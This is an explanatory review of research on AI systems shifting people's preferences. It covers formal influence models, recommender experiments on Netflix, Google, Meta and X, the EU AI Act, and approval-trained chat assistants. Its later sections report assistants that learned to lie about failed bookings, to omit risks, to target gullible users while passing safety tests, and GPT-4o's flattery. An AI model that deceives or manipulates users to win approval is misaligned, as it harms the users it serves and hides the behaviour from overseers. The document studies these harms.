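EU_θ(π) is the expected total score of behaviour π when the self θ judges every step. Among the behaviours that pass, the system picks one that can't be improved for one self without making it worse for another.

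Inaction is the only option that passes the rule in Bob's case. The original Bob scores each week of conspiracy theories 110 points below inaction, so he vetoes every one. *Constructive Alignment* criticises the rule as so cautious that in practice it would often recommend doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues accept much of this criticism, and say that if no action passes, it may be worth asking whether anyone should build the system.

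The rule doesn't always recommend inaction, and it can permit troubling influence that leaves a user worse off by their own scoring. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. His disappointment gives him a score of −1. An AI system can make him anxious about dehydration until he aims for three units, and since he always falls one short of his target, he then drinks two. Whether Charlie aims for two, three or four units, he would rather drink two than one, so every possible Charlie approves of the influence. But the anxious Charlie scores his situation at −5, losing one point for missing his target and four for the anxiety.

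The rule misses this because each self compares only the system's actions. When the anxious Charlie is the judge, his four points of anxiety count equally against every option, so they cancel out. The calm Charlie's scores don't include them. No self is worse off by its own scores, yet Charlie now has a larger worry in place of a mild disappointment. Carroll and colleagues say this outcome is hard to assess.

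Selves who may never exist also have a veto. Suppose a tutoring program could make a pupil hate learning if it taught her badly enough. The pupil who hates learning is one of the selves the program could bring about, and she would rather have no lessons, so she can veto good teaching that would never have produced her. A more powerful system can bring about more selves, and each of them has a veto over what it does.

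### The same scores with a better story

Diana lies on the sofa, tired, scrolling through bad news on her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. When she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. A nudge gets her moving and energises her, and she then scores nudges at +100 and being left alone at −100. Once energised, she also wants the trainer to nudge her whenever she is tired, though she knows she won't like it at the time.

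These scores are the same as Bob's, and the system's actions have the same effects. Carroll and colleagues changed only the story, but many people who would condemn Bob's conversion would approve of Diana's trainer. Others would call the trainer paternalistic and say it should respect a tired woman's wish for peace.

An objective that depends only on the scores and the effects of each action gives the same result for Bob and Diana. If the system should leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, any such objective is wrong for at least one of them. A designer who knew which case she had could choose a different objective for each, but a general assistant or a social media feed handles thousands of cases, many of which nobody has classified in advance.

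One could object that the description is incomplete, and that proper scores would distinguish a conspiracy theory from a morning run. The researchers agree that something is missing but doubt that anyone could collect all of it as scores. People in very different situations may well give similar ratings, especially since one person's 100 points need not mean the same as another's.

The stories differ mostly in how the change comes about. Diana presumably installed the trainer herself. She can see what the nudge is meant to make her do, and she can ignore it or delete the app. Bob's system works by giving him false beliefs, which weaken his ability to see what has happened to him. Ammann's standard depends on facts like these, which the four scores leave out. A formal definition of legitimacy may still be possible, but it would need more information than how each self rates each action. Carroll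 and colleagues suggest letting people also score the change from one self to another, which would add meta-preferences to the model. Tired Diana could then dislike the nudge and still approve of becoming someone who exercises.

### Limits on how far a system may change someone

*Constructive Alignment*, a workshop paper published in February 2026, proposes limiting how far a system can shift a person's preferences from a baseline. The designer chooses the baseline, such as minimal intervention by the system, and estimates how the person's preferences would develop under it. At each time t, the designer measures the distance Δ(t) between the average preferences expected with the system and those expected under the baseline. The system must keep every Δ(t) below a maximum and their sum within a fixed budget.

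Suppose the original Bob is at 0, the converted Bob is at 1, the maximum distance is 0.2 and the budget is 2. Full conversion exceeds the maximum at once. A lasting shift of 0.2 stays within the maximum but uses up the budget in ten steps. A harmless new interest that lasts for years could therefore exceed the budget. If the maximum were higher, a larger change that soon wears off might stay within both limits.

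The paper presents the first limit as a limit on speed, but the formula restricts how far the person may be from the baseline at any moment, so a sudden jump to 0.2 and a slow drift to 0.2 both pass. To limit speed, the designer would have to restrict how much Δ grows from one step to the next. The formula also uses averages, so it could miss a system that was equally likely to push someone to either end of a political scale, because her average position might not move at all. Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence would count this as influence, because it compares the probabilities of all the paths.

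Even a repaired limit would treat Bob and Diana alike, since both move from 0 to 1. The designer could allow Diana's change by choosing a different baseline. The paper suggests that the baseline in education might be a human tutor, and by analogy Diana's might be a human trainer. But a designer who chooses a human trainer as Diana's baseline and an empty screen as Bob's has already decided which influence is acceptable.

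Other constraints in the paper better distinguish Bob's conversion from Diana's nudge. One forbids a system from increasing factual errors in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences. If the conspiracy theories are false, this rules out the conversion and allows the nudge. It works because it depends on whether the beliefs are true, which the scores left out. It can't help with changes that involve no factual error, such as when a feed slowly makes someone care more about luxury. Another constraint requires that the person endorse the change afterward. The converted Bob would, so on its own this constraint has the same weakness as final reward.

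Tomašev and colleagues face the choice in another form. Their model assumes that each set of social conditions has values that suit it best, and it measures how well people adapt against those values. If Bob's neighbours all became conspiracy theorists and shunned anyone who disagreed, converting him could count as successful adaptation. The researchers say they make no ethical recommendation and that resisting a social process may sometimes be morally necessary. Their model can estimate how quickly an assistant lets people change, but someone else must decide whether they should change.

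*Constructive Alignment* accepts that, even with its limits, alignment remains underdetermined until someone decides which changes are improvements. It leaves the baseline, the budget and the measure of distance open. It also gives a case where a baseline of no intervention would do harm. If a person's addiction would get worse without intervention, a system that must keep her close to that course can do little to help her change it.

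## Recommendation feeds on large platforms

Carroll and colleagues invented Bob, so they knew how he would react to each action. Companies don't know this about their users, but they can test it by giving some users a different feed and comparing them with the rest. Outside researchers have run such experiments too, sometimes without the company's help. Feeds have many chances to influence people. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) report in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* that recommendations lead to about 80% of viewing on Netflix, where people watched nearly 97 billion hours in the first half of 2026.

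### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a measure of how much a firm can change the people on its platform by changing its algorithm. To calculate it, a researcher chooses a group of people U, a set F of changes the firm could make, and something to measure about each person, such as how many minutes of political video she watches in a week. The firm's performative power is then:

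P = max over f in F of (1/|U|) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here z(u) is the measurement for person u under the present algorithm, z_f(u) is what it would be if the firm made the change f, and dist is the distance between the two. E averages over chance, and the sum runs over everyone in the group. Performative power is the average distance people would move if the firm made whichever available change moves them most.

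Suppose a video platform has four viewers. Two light viewers watch 20 minutes of political video a week, and two heavy viewers watch 40. One change to the algorithm would add 10 minutes to everyone's viewing, so the average distance is 10 minutes. Another would cut the light viewers to 0 and raise the heavy viewers to 70. Each light viewer would move by 20 minutes and each heavy viewer by 30, so the average distance is 25. If these are the only changes the company could make, its performative power is the larger average, 25 minutes. Measuring only total viewing would miss most of the second change's effect, because average viewing would rise only from 30 minutes to 35.

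A platform's measured performative power depends on which outcome the researcher chooses. A platform might have a lot of power over how long people watch videos and very little over their political values. Ammann treats performative power as a measure of a firm's ability to change its customers' values, but this works only if z(u), the data recorded about each user, measures values. Researchers have mostly measured clicks. Performative power can also be measured over the people who make the videos. Hardt and colleagues suggest that a platform could reward creators for consistency, which would make their videos' popularity easier to predict.

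A firm with little performative power gains little from steering. Hardt and colleagues proved that

loss from learning alone ≤ lowest possible loss + 4LP

where L is the most that the loss can change when a person's data move by one unit. The lowest possible loss is that of the performatively optimal model, which takes its own influence into account. If L is 1 and P is 0.01, a firm that ignores its influence gives up at most 0.04. It may as well predict people as they are.

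Hardt and colleagues also studied what gives a firm this power, using a model in which people change themselves to get a favourable decision from an algorithm. The firm has more power if it can personalise its decisions. It has less if people have good alternatives, because they will leave if the burden of changing outweighs the benefit of staying. If two firms offer perfect substitutes, the power of each can fall to zero. This assumes that people switch to the better service at once, which is hard for someone whose friends all post on the same platform. The assumption fits Kalra's experiment in India better, where many of the users who got random feeds moved to other apps.

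### Measurements of power over clicks

*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured the performative power of search engines. Its starting point was a competition case in which the European Commission fined Google's parent company 2.42 billion euros in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service in search results. The case made it important to know how much traffic a website loses when Google moves it down the page.

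The researchers wrote a browser extension that randomly chose an arrangement of results for each search and applied it in about 40 milliseconds, before the user saw the page. Over five months, 85 participants made 45,625 usable clicks, nearly all of them on Google. Google's top result normally got 43% of clicks. It got 24% when the extension swapped it with the second result, and lost more than half its clicks when swapped with the third. On pages with shopping boxes, the lower position, the boxes and the advertisements together reduced its clicks by 66%.

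The swap of the top two results shows that Google's performative power over clicks on the first result is at least 0.19. It could be higher because Google could make larger changes than the researchers did. The researchers had contacted the participants personally, so the figure may differ for the public, although the Commission had reported a similar effect in Britain for a move of two places.

In every arrangement, whichever result came first got the most clicks on average. A search engine that learned only from clicks would therefore tend to confirm almost any order it started with. The rankings were close to performatively stable, like the music school's forecast of 40%. Google's order still partly reflected relevance, since its first choice got more clicks in the top position than other results did when placed there.

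Rearranging search results can change what people click without changing their preferences. Someone looking for train times may click the first plausible-looking link, then click a different one tomorrow if the order changes. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that if stable preferences alone determined clicks, rearranging the page would have no effect. The effect they found could come from limited attention or from trust in Google, neither of which has to change a person's preferences.

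*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) estimates that recommending a title on Netflix nearly triples the chance that someone watches it. But 93% of the difference in viewing between recommended titles and the rest comes from how Netflix chooses whom to recommend each title to. Some of the people it chooses would probably have watched the title anyway, and others respond to recommendations more than most users do. Attributing the whole difference to steering would therefore greatly overestimate Netflix's influence.

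### Ammann and Carroll on who does the steering

Ammann builds on the concept of performative power in *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*. She argues that a firm with enough performative power can act as if it were choosing among possible futures and then predicting the one it chose. Because firms profit from predictable behaviour, for example through advertising, she expects them to steer people towards values that are simpler, more alike or more polarised. As evidence, she cites studies in which platforms recommended less diverse content over time.

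As noted earlier, Carroll objected that most recommenders were myopic in 2023, that clickbait can make people less predictable, and that the loss of diversity is mostly an accidental side effect. He also thought that focusing on performative power missed the core of the problem, because it directs attention to firms that choose to steer people for profit. He saw such steering as a matter for policy and rules against misuse, but well-meaning firms face the problem too. Performative power, as he reads it, also measures how far a firm can move people in a single step, whereas reinforcement learning deals with many steps and already accounts for how people adapt to the system in what it optimises.

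The single-step objection is only partly convincing. A researcher could treat the release of a long-horizon recommender as one change and measure how much people's values had shifted a year later. This would include effects that built up over many recommendations. But it would not explain why the recommender selected those recommendations, and Carroll's distinction between accidental and incentivised influence depends on that reason.

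Ammann largely agreed with Carroll, but replied that the label still depends on whether one treats the model, the firm or the whole economy as the optimiser.

A myopic model's influence on people's tastes is accidental, but the firm that runs it may be optimising over a longer period. Hardt and colleagues list A/B testing as one way for a firm to take its own influence into account. In an A/B test, a company gives two groups of users different versions and compares the results. If it keeps the version that brings more people back, it may be choosing the one that gave people new habits, as in the first section's example of two recommenders. In the Netflix test that Aridor and colleagues describe, one group kept an old version of the algorithm for 60 days while the other received each improvement as engineers released it. Such tests are meant to measure long-term progress, and they run long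 enough for people's viewing habits to change.

The selection could also happen between companies. For example, ten companies might each release one feed and never test another. If investors fund the feeds with the most viewing and the other companies close, the feeds that survive after a few years may be the ones that happened to build strong habits, although no company chose its feed for that reason. Ammann is particularly worried about a future economy in which AI systems also make many of these business decisions.

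The remedy depends on where the incentive comes from. If it is in the model's objective, engineers can change the objective. If it is in the firm's tests, managers would have to stop choosing versions by how often people return, or at least check how the winning version affected users. If it comes from competition for users, a single company that held back might lose them to its rivals, so a law or an agreement between companies would probably do more.

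Selection by a firm usually shapes models much less than training does. A company may compare a few dozen versions in a year, whereas training adjusts a model's parameters after every batch of clicks. But experiments by Krueger and colleagues showed that selection among myopic learners can be enough to bring out influence that ordinary training does not. So Carroll can be right about the models and Ammann about the companies that run them.

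Sometimes a platform becomes more engaging even though that was not the goal of its model or its managers. For example, *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* describes a temporary content moderation campaign that was meant to promote social good but left the platform more engaging.

### Popularity bias

The loss of diversity that Ammann mentions is called popularity bias. Recommenders learn from records of what people have watched, clicked or bought, and popular items produce far more of these records. If a system has little data on a person's interest in an obscure film, recommending a hit is safer, and doing so produces still more records for the hit.

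Aridor and colleagues use a simple model of a recommender that shows each person her favourite title if it can identify it, and a hit if it can't. In an invented example, 500 of 1,000 viewers would most enjoy a hit, 350 a moderately popular drama and 150 an obscure documentary. A recommender that identifies 40% of the drama's audience and 10% of the documentary's shows the drama to 140 people, the documentary to 15 and the hit to the other 845. If engineers raise those rates to 60% and 12%, the drama goes to 210 people, the documentary to 18 and the hit to 772. Most of the gain goes to the drama, because the system has enough data to find its audience and that audience is large enough to matter.

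In a Netflix test involving 8,559,252 subscribers between February and April 2025, those with an improved recommendation algorithm watched more and relied more on recommendations. Both recommendations and viewing shifted from the most popular titles to moderately popular ones, while the least popular titles hardly gained.

Netflix's system became better at predicting people, and what they watched became more varied. This is evidence against the idea that more accurate prediction must make people more alike. It also supports Carroll's view that popularity bias is a side effect, since the bias seems to come from a lack of data and to shrink when the system improves. All the researchers worked for Netflix during the study, so an independent replication would be useful.

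Both groups had a recommender, so the comparison also can't show whether Netflix's recommendations make viewing more or less varied than it would be without them. Other research is mixed. Aridor and colleagues cite experiments in which personalised recommendations spread people across more products than a general list did, but also work in which classic recommenders concentrated consumption on popular items.

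Viewing across a platform can also stay varied while each person's tastes narrow. If ten viewers who used to watch a bit of everything each switch to a different single genre, the platform's total viewing might be as varied as before. A count of popular and unpopular titles would miss this kind of narrowing, which Ammann illustrates with an assistant that reduces someone's diet to burgers and fries.

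### Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election

If feeds change people's political attitudes, replacing the algorithm should change them too. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of this during the 2020 election in the United States. It was one of several experiments that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran with independent academics. For three months, the researchers gave some consenting users a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, instead of the usual algorithmic one.

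Guess and colleagues found that users with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw fewer posts that were uncivil or contained slurs. But the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

Other experiments in the collaboration had similar results. Showing people less content from politically like-minded sources did not change their attitudes, and neither did showing them fewer reshared posts (summarised in the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*). In a commentary on the studies, *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, Garcia (2023) wrote that they show the limits of changing feeds as a way to depolarise people.

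These null results are evidence about the changes the researchers made, but much weaker evidence that Meta has little performative power over attitudes. Performative power depends on the most effective change the company could make, so showing that a firm has almost none requires testing many changes, even though a test of one change can show that it has some.

As in Kalra's experiment, the participants had used the algorithmic feed beforehand, so comparing the groups would not have shown any lasting effect the feed had already had on them.

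### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, avoided this problem by including people who had not been using the algorithm. In this experiment, mentioned earlier, political views moved to the right when the algorithm was turned on and did not move back when it was turned off. The researchers ran it independently of the company in the summer of 2023, when X users could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed.

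They recruited active users in the United States through the polling firm YouGov and paid them to keep to a feed chosen at random for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 who finished, about a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand. The results at the end were:

| Result after seven weeks | Stayed on chronological | Switched to algorithmic | Stayed on algorithmic | Switched to chronological |
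|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for Republican policy priorities (0 to 1) | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Negative towards Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follows a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the algorithm on had a statistically significant effect on all four results, but switching it off had no significant effect on any of them. People who switched it on moved a small amount, 0.12 standard deviations, in a conservative direction on an index that combined all the questions about policy and current events. The effect appeared to come from Republicans and independents and to leave Democrats largely unaffected, but the sample was too small to be sure.

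Among people who had been using the chronological feed, the share giving the answer about the Trump investigations rose by 5.5 percentage points, so X's performative power over that answer, in Hardt and colleagues' sense, was at least 0.055.

Neither switch had a significant effect on which party people identified with or on affective polarisation, which is the difference between how warmly people feel about their own party and about the other one.

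The researchers also collected the first 100 posts from both feeds for several hundred participants. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged about 13,200 likes, compared with 2,800 in the other feed. Posts from news organisations were 58% less common in the algorithmic feed, and posts from political activists were 27% more common. Conservative posts were 20% more common and liberal posts 3% more common.

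People who switched the algorithm on began to follow more conservative activists, and people who switched it off kept following the accounts they already followed. This could explain why the effect went in only one direction. Suppose someone follows 50 accounts that each post once a day. The algorithm then shows her posts from five activists who each post ten times a day, and she follows them. If she goes back to the chronological feed, half of the 100 posts she gets each day will still come from the activists.

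Another possible explanation is that people who had chosen the chronological feed over the default algorithmic one reacted differently for reasons the researchers couldn't observe. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but their data would not have included a trait such as a stronger wish for control.

### Re-ranking particular posts

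Researchers can also change a feed in more specific ways. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) explains how to do this with a browser extension, without the platform's help. The extension reads the feed as it loads, finds the posts relevant to the experiment, such as those about politics, and shows the user a rearranged feed.

Gauthier and colleagues mention an experiment on X in which researchers raised or lowered the position of posts that expressed anti-democratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party. This influenced affective polarisation, although switching the whole algorithm on or off had not. Targeted reordering can apparently have effects that a change of feed does not, which is a good reason not to treat the earlier null results as a limit on a platform's power.

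Taking people off a platform entirely is a larger change. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook became less politically polarised. In a similar experiment during the 2020 election, deactivation seemed to reduce support for Trump, but the effect fell short of the threshold the researchers had set beforehand.

### Whether the changes on X were changes in values

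The experiment on X measured attitudes, some of which depend heavily on beliefs. Someone may think less of Zelensky because she has read posts accusing him of corruption, while her view of corruption stays the same. The question about policy priorities is closer to a measure of values, since it is about what matters. But someone who sees more posts about crime may rank crime higher because she thinks it is increasing, even if she cares no more about safety than before.

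Party identification and feelings about the parties, which tend to be more stable, did not change. The researchers didn't check whether the new attitudes lasted once people were free to choose their feed again. The experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X show that feeds change what people see, and that one feed changed some political attitudes and whom people follow. They don't show a change in values, though they don't rule out one that takes years.

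The experiment also can't settle which kind of influence this was, because it measured the effect on users and not the algorithm's objective. X's algorithm promoted posts that get a lot of engagement. If conservative activists happen to write such posts, the political shift could be an accidental side effect of ranking by engagement. If people who follow more activists go on to use X more, a system trained over a long enough period could score better by causing the shift. Someone at X could also have told engineers to favour conservative posts. Elon Musk had bought the company less than a year before the experiment, but Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study that found the algorithm already favouring right-wing content in 2016, under different owners.

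By Ammann's standard, the case is mixed. The users chose whom to follow and could unfollow anyone. They could also leave the algorithmic feed by switching tabs, but those who did kept the attitudes they had, perhaps because the accounts they had found through the algorithm still filled their feed. Turning off an algorithm gives people less control than it appears to if the algorithm's earlier suggestions stay in place.

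### Training for long-term engagement

Carroll's prediction that systems will learn to change people on purpose depends on companies training them over long horizons. He cited a survey of reinforcement learning methods to support his remark that companies were already trying multi-step objectives in many recommenders. He also expected most advanced AI systems to move in this direction, because a system that only imitates people can't do much better than they do.

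We can't tell from engineers' trials of these methods how many people's feeds use them, or how far ahead the systems optimize. A 30-minute session and a year of membership are both long-term compared with a single click, but over a year a system has much more opportunity to benefit from a change in someone's tastes.

Long-term testing is easier to document than long-term training. Netflix's 60-day test is one example, and the company tests each change separately before adding it. The models in such a system may all be myopic while the company selects for effects that take weeks to appear. A rule requiring recommenders to have short horizons would not prevent this selection.

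Outside researchers could look for signs of long-horizon training in the feeds. The simulated recommender that Kasirzadeh and Evans studied got fewer clicks early on, because it showed people posts they disliked, but got more clicks later. A browser extension could record whether a real feed keeps showing someone posts she ignores, just before she starts engaging more with something else. X's tendency to show posts with many likes is consistent with myopic ranking, but a system with a longer horizon would probably show many popular posts as well.

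### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques "with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads her to a decision she would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

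Because the rule includes the words "or the effect", a company can break it without intending to distort anyone's behaviour. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 confirm that the ban can apply without an intention to cause harm. They also exclude lawful persuasion from the ban.

An ordinary feed would still be a difficult case. Its effects count only if they come from one of the listed techniques, and it isn't obvious that sorting posts by predicted clicks is subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) discuss how to define these terms in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, a critique of a draft of the law. On a narrow definition, a technique is subliminal only if people don't notice what influences them, so feeds may not qualify, because users can see every post. They prefer a broader definition, on which a technique can also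 be subliminal if people are likely to be unaware of how the influence works, or of its effect on how they form their values and beliefs. Many feeds might meet this definition.

The criteria for calling a recommender "purposefully manipulative" draw on work by Carroll, Chan and colleagues: whether training rewarded the influence, whether the system acts as if it were planning to cause it, and how far people are unaware of it. A myopic recommender would probably not qualify, but one that had learned to show people posts they dislike in order to polarise them might.

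Franklin and colleagues' criticism most relevant to value change is that the law protects behaviour but not preferences. A system could change what someone wants now and cause harmful behaviour much later. Suppose a feed gradually gives a 16-year-old boy a taste for gambling. At 25 he gambles away his savings, knowing the odds and doing what he wants. A court that looked only at his decision to gamble might find nothing wrong with it, because the feed had changed his preferences nine years earlier. Franklin and colleagues propose that the law should also ban AI systems that "purposefully and materially manipulate or distort" people's preferences.

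This would close part of the gap, but it would be hard to enforce. Gauthier and colleagues needed thousands of volunteers to detect a small shift in attitudes over seven weeks, and a court would have to trace a change in preferences over years. The court would also have to decide which changes count as distortion. If the same feed had led the boy to love chess, few people would want to ban the feed. The proposed wording also covers only purposeful manipulation, so it would not apply to a myopic feed that accidentally gave him a taste for gambling, even though the existing ban on distorting behaviour covers unintended effects.

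## Chat assistants trained on their users' approval

In Ammann's example of burgers and fries, a personal AI assistant narrows the diner's tastes. She argues that people can rarely spell out everything they want, so an assistant has to predict the rest.

Companies make today's chat assistants by training a language model on existing text, then training it further on people's judgements of its replies. Usually, paid annotators compare pairs of replies, and a second model, called a preference model, learns to predict which reply a person would choose. The company then trains the assistant by reinforcement learning, using the preference model's predictions as the reward. Some companies also use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users. Such an assistant is a predictor because its reward depends on how well it anticipates what people will approve of.

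### Approval from a user who has already changed

An assistant can earn a thumbs-up by giving a better answer, or by excessive agreement or flattery, which researchers call sycophancy. Neither requires changing the user. Flattery may make her more stubborn, for example, but she would have approved of it without that change. Training on approval incentivises changing her only if the change itself leads her to approve.

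Suppose many people who can't decide whether to give up the violin ask an assistant for advice. A balanced reply gets a thumbs-up from 60% of them. A one-sided reply in favour of giving up convinces half of them. It gets a thumbs-up from 90% of those it convinces and 40% of the rest, or 65% overall. If it convinced nobody, it would get only 40%, less than the balanced reply. Training on approval therefore favours the one-sided reply because it changes people's minds.

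The woman presses the button after reading the reply, so the assistant gets its score from someone it may already have changed. This resembles final reward, the objective under which a person's last self judges everything, but here the change needs only one message. Short horizons therefore protect people less from chat assistants than from recommenders. Narrowing the tastes of Ammann's diner, by contrast, takes months. Training would need a much longer horizon to reward that, unless the company chose between assistants by how satisfied their long-standing users were.

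### Simulated users who reward harmful advice

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what an assistant learns from users whose approval is easy to exploit. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training and rarely gave harmful advice. Another language model wrote about 128,000 opening prompts for 28 kinds of situation, such as gambling or booking a flight. Language models also played the users and rated the replies. In each round, the researchers trained the assistant to produce more replies like those in the highest-rated conversations and fewer like those in the lowest-rated ones. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

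The assistant learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds in all four settings:

| Setting | Simulated user | What the assistant learned | Whether changing the user raised the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Strongly wants to do something harmful, such as drinking or stealing | To encourage it | No, the user already wanted to do it |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals an opinion | To agree, even with extreme views | No, the user already held the opinion |
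| Booking | Wants a ticket, but can't see that the booking tool has failed | To claim that the booking succeeded, or to cast doubt on the trip | Yes, the user had to believe the claim or hesitate about the trip |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the risks | Yes, users who went ahead had a good experience and rated later replies higher |

In the therapy and politics settings, agreement was enough to earn approval, so any further effect on the user would be a side effect. In the booking and advice settings, the assistant had an incentive to change what users believed or decided. The advice setting is weaker evidence than the booking one because the researchers designed it so that users enjoyed the harmful choice and rewarded the assistant for it, which they call unrealistic.

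These were changes in beliefs and decisions. Williams and colleagues call the behaviour "feedback gaming" and reserve "feedback tampering" for deeper and more lasting manipulation, such as changing a user's preferences or values. They also tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, but the training was unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly. We can therefore learn little from their experiments about slow changes like the diner's.

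### Finding the susceptible 2%

Most people probably don't reward a therapist for encouraging them to drink, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of users, only some of whom were susceptible. Background notes described the susceptible users as gullible or over-dependent on the therapist, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the assistant learned to encourage those users' harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It also learned to tell the groups apart when the notes did not call anyone gullible.

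An invented example shows why training on approval leads an assistant to treat so small a group differently. Suppose 98 of 100 users each have a 90% chance of approving of honest advice and a 10% chance of approving of harmful encouragement. For the other two, the chances are 30% and 90%. Giving everyone honest advice gets an average approval of 88.8%, and giving everyone encouragement gets 11.6%. An assistant that encourages only the two susceptible users and gives the rest honest advice gets 90%. The company would see average approval rise by 1.2 percentage points, which looks like an ordinary improvement.

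Standard tests can miss this behaviour too. When 2% of the users in training were susceptible, the assistant scored the same as the original model on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when those examples made up 75% of the data.

The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data, which helped in some settings. In the booking setting, the assistant stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk users out of making them, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. With the filter, the assistant went from giving users false beliefs to doing something closer to changing their preferences, which is harder to detect.

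Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned similar behaviour, but all the users were simulated. The experiments show that models can learn through training to find people who reward bad advice, but they don't measure how common such people are. The result is still worrying by Ammann's standard of self-determination. The booking users couldn't correct the mistake because they couldn't see it, and in the therapy setting the assistant singled out the people least likely to question what it told them.

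This kind of targeting is easier when an assistant is trained on users' ratings than on annotators' ratings, because it usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its reply. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, nevertheless argues for learning what each user wants. If 60% of annotators prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful qualifications, a model trained on the average learns to be direct and serves the minority badly. Gârbacea accepts that personalisation brings risks of manipulation and value lock-in, but considers them manageable if every version of the assistant keeps the same safety limits. Such limits would forbid encouraging theft but would protect the diner less, because suggesting a burger breaks no safety rule.

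### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

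A small change in the weight given to users' ratings can be enough to favor flattery over honesty. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while users' ratings score them at 0.5 and 0.9. If users' ratings have a weight of w and the main signal has a weight of 1 − w, the honest reply gets 0.8 − 0.3w and the flattering reply gets 0.6 + 0.3w. The honest reply scores higher as long as w is below one third. Raising w from 0.3 to 0.4 would therefore put the flattering reply ahead, even if both signals still gave the same scores.

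Users' approval also influenced OpenAI's decision to release the update. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and followed the users' response. Pleasing users could thus help a model both in training and in the company's tests, as with recommenders that companies choose by how often people return.

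This is good evidence that training on approval can make a widely used assistant more flattering, but weaker evidence about how much of the change came from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not compare versions trained with and without those ratings. It described changes in the model's replies but did not measure whether users had changed. A flattering reply can earn a thumbs-up without changing the user's opinions, so any lasting influence on users was probably accidental.

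Users had little chance to correct for the flattery. OpenAI expected the update to be subtle and did not announce it proactively. A woman who asked the assistant that weekend whether to leave her job could reject its enthusiasm, but she had no way to know that the assistant might have been less enthusiastic a week earlier.

OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should discourage flattery that people tire of, but it could also reward an assistant for making people dependent. Someone who no longer trusts her own judgement may report high satisfaction because the assistant always tells her what to do. Lengthening a recommender's time horizon to get rid of clickbait has the same problem.

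### What flattery does to someone in a quarrel

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied how agreement affects people seeking advice. They first took 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged the writer to be at fault in every post, but 11 language models sided with the writer in 51% of them on average.

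In one experiment, 804 people read about a quarrel taken from the forum, imagined they were the writer, and read an AI reply that either supported or criticised them. In another, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with an assistant for eight rounds. The researchers told half of the assistants to treat the participant's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other half to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

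People who discussed a real quarrel with the supportive assistant rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right, on a seven-point scale, than people who used the critical one. They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologise, make amends or change their own behaviour. For the quarrels from the forum, the differences were larger, at 2.04 and 1.45 points. No measured trait, such as personality or attitude to AI, significantly changed these effects, so susceptibility may not be limited to unusually gullible people.

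The live experiment had no neutral assistant, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from flattery. If a neutral assistant would have left people at 4.5, support raised their ratings by half a point and criticism lowered them by half a point. But criticism might account for the whole difference. Critical replies that made innocent people feel guilty would also produce a difference in these ratings.

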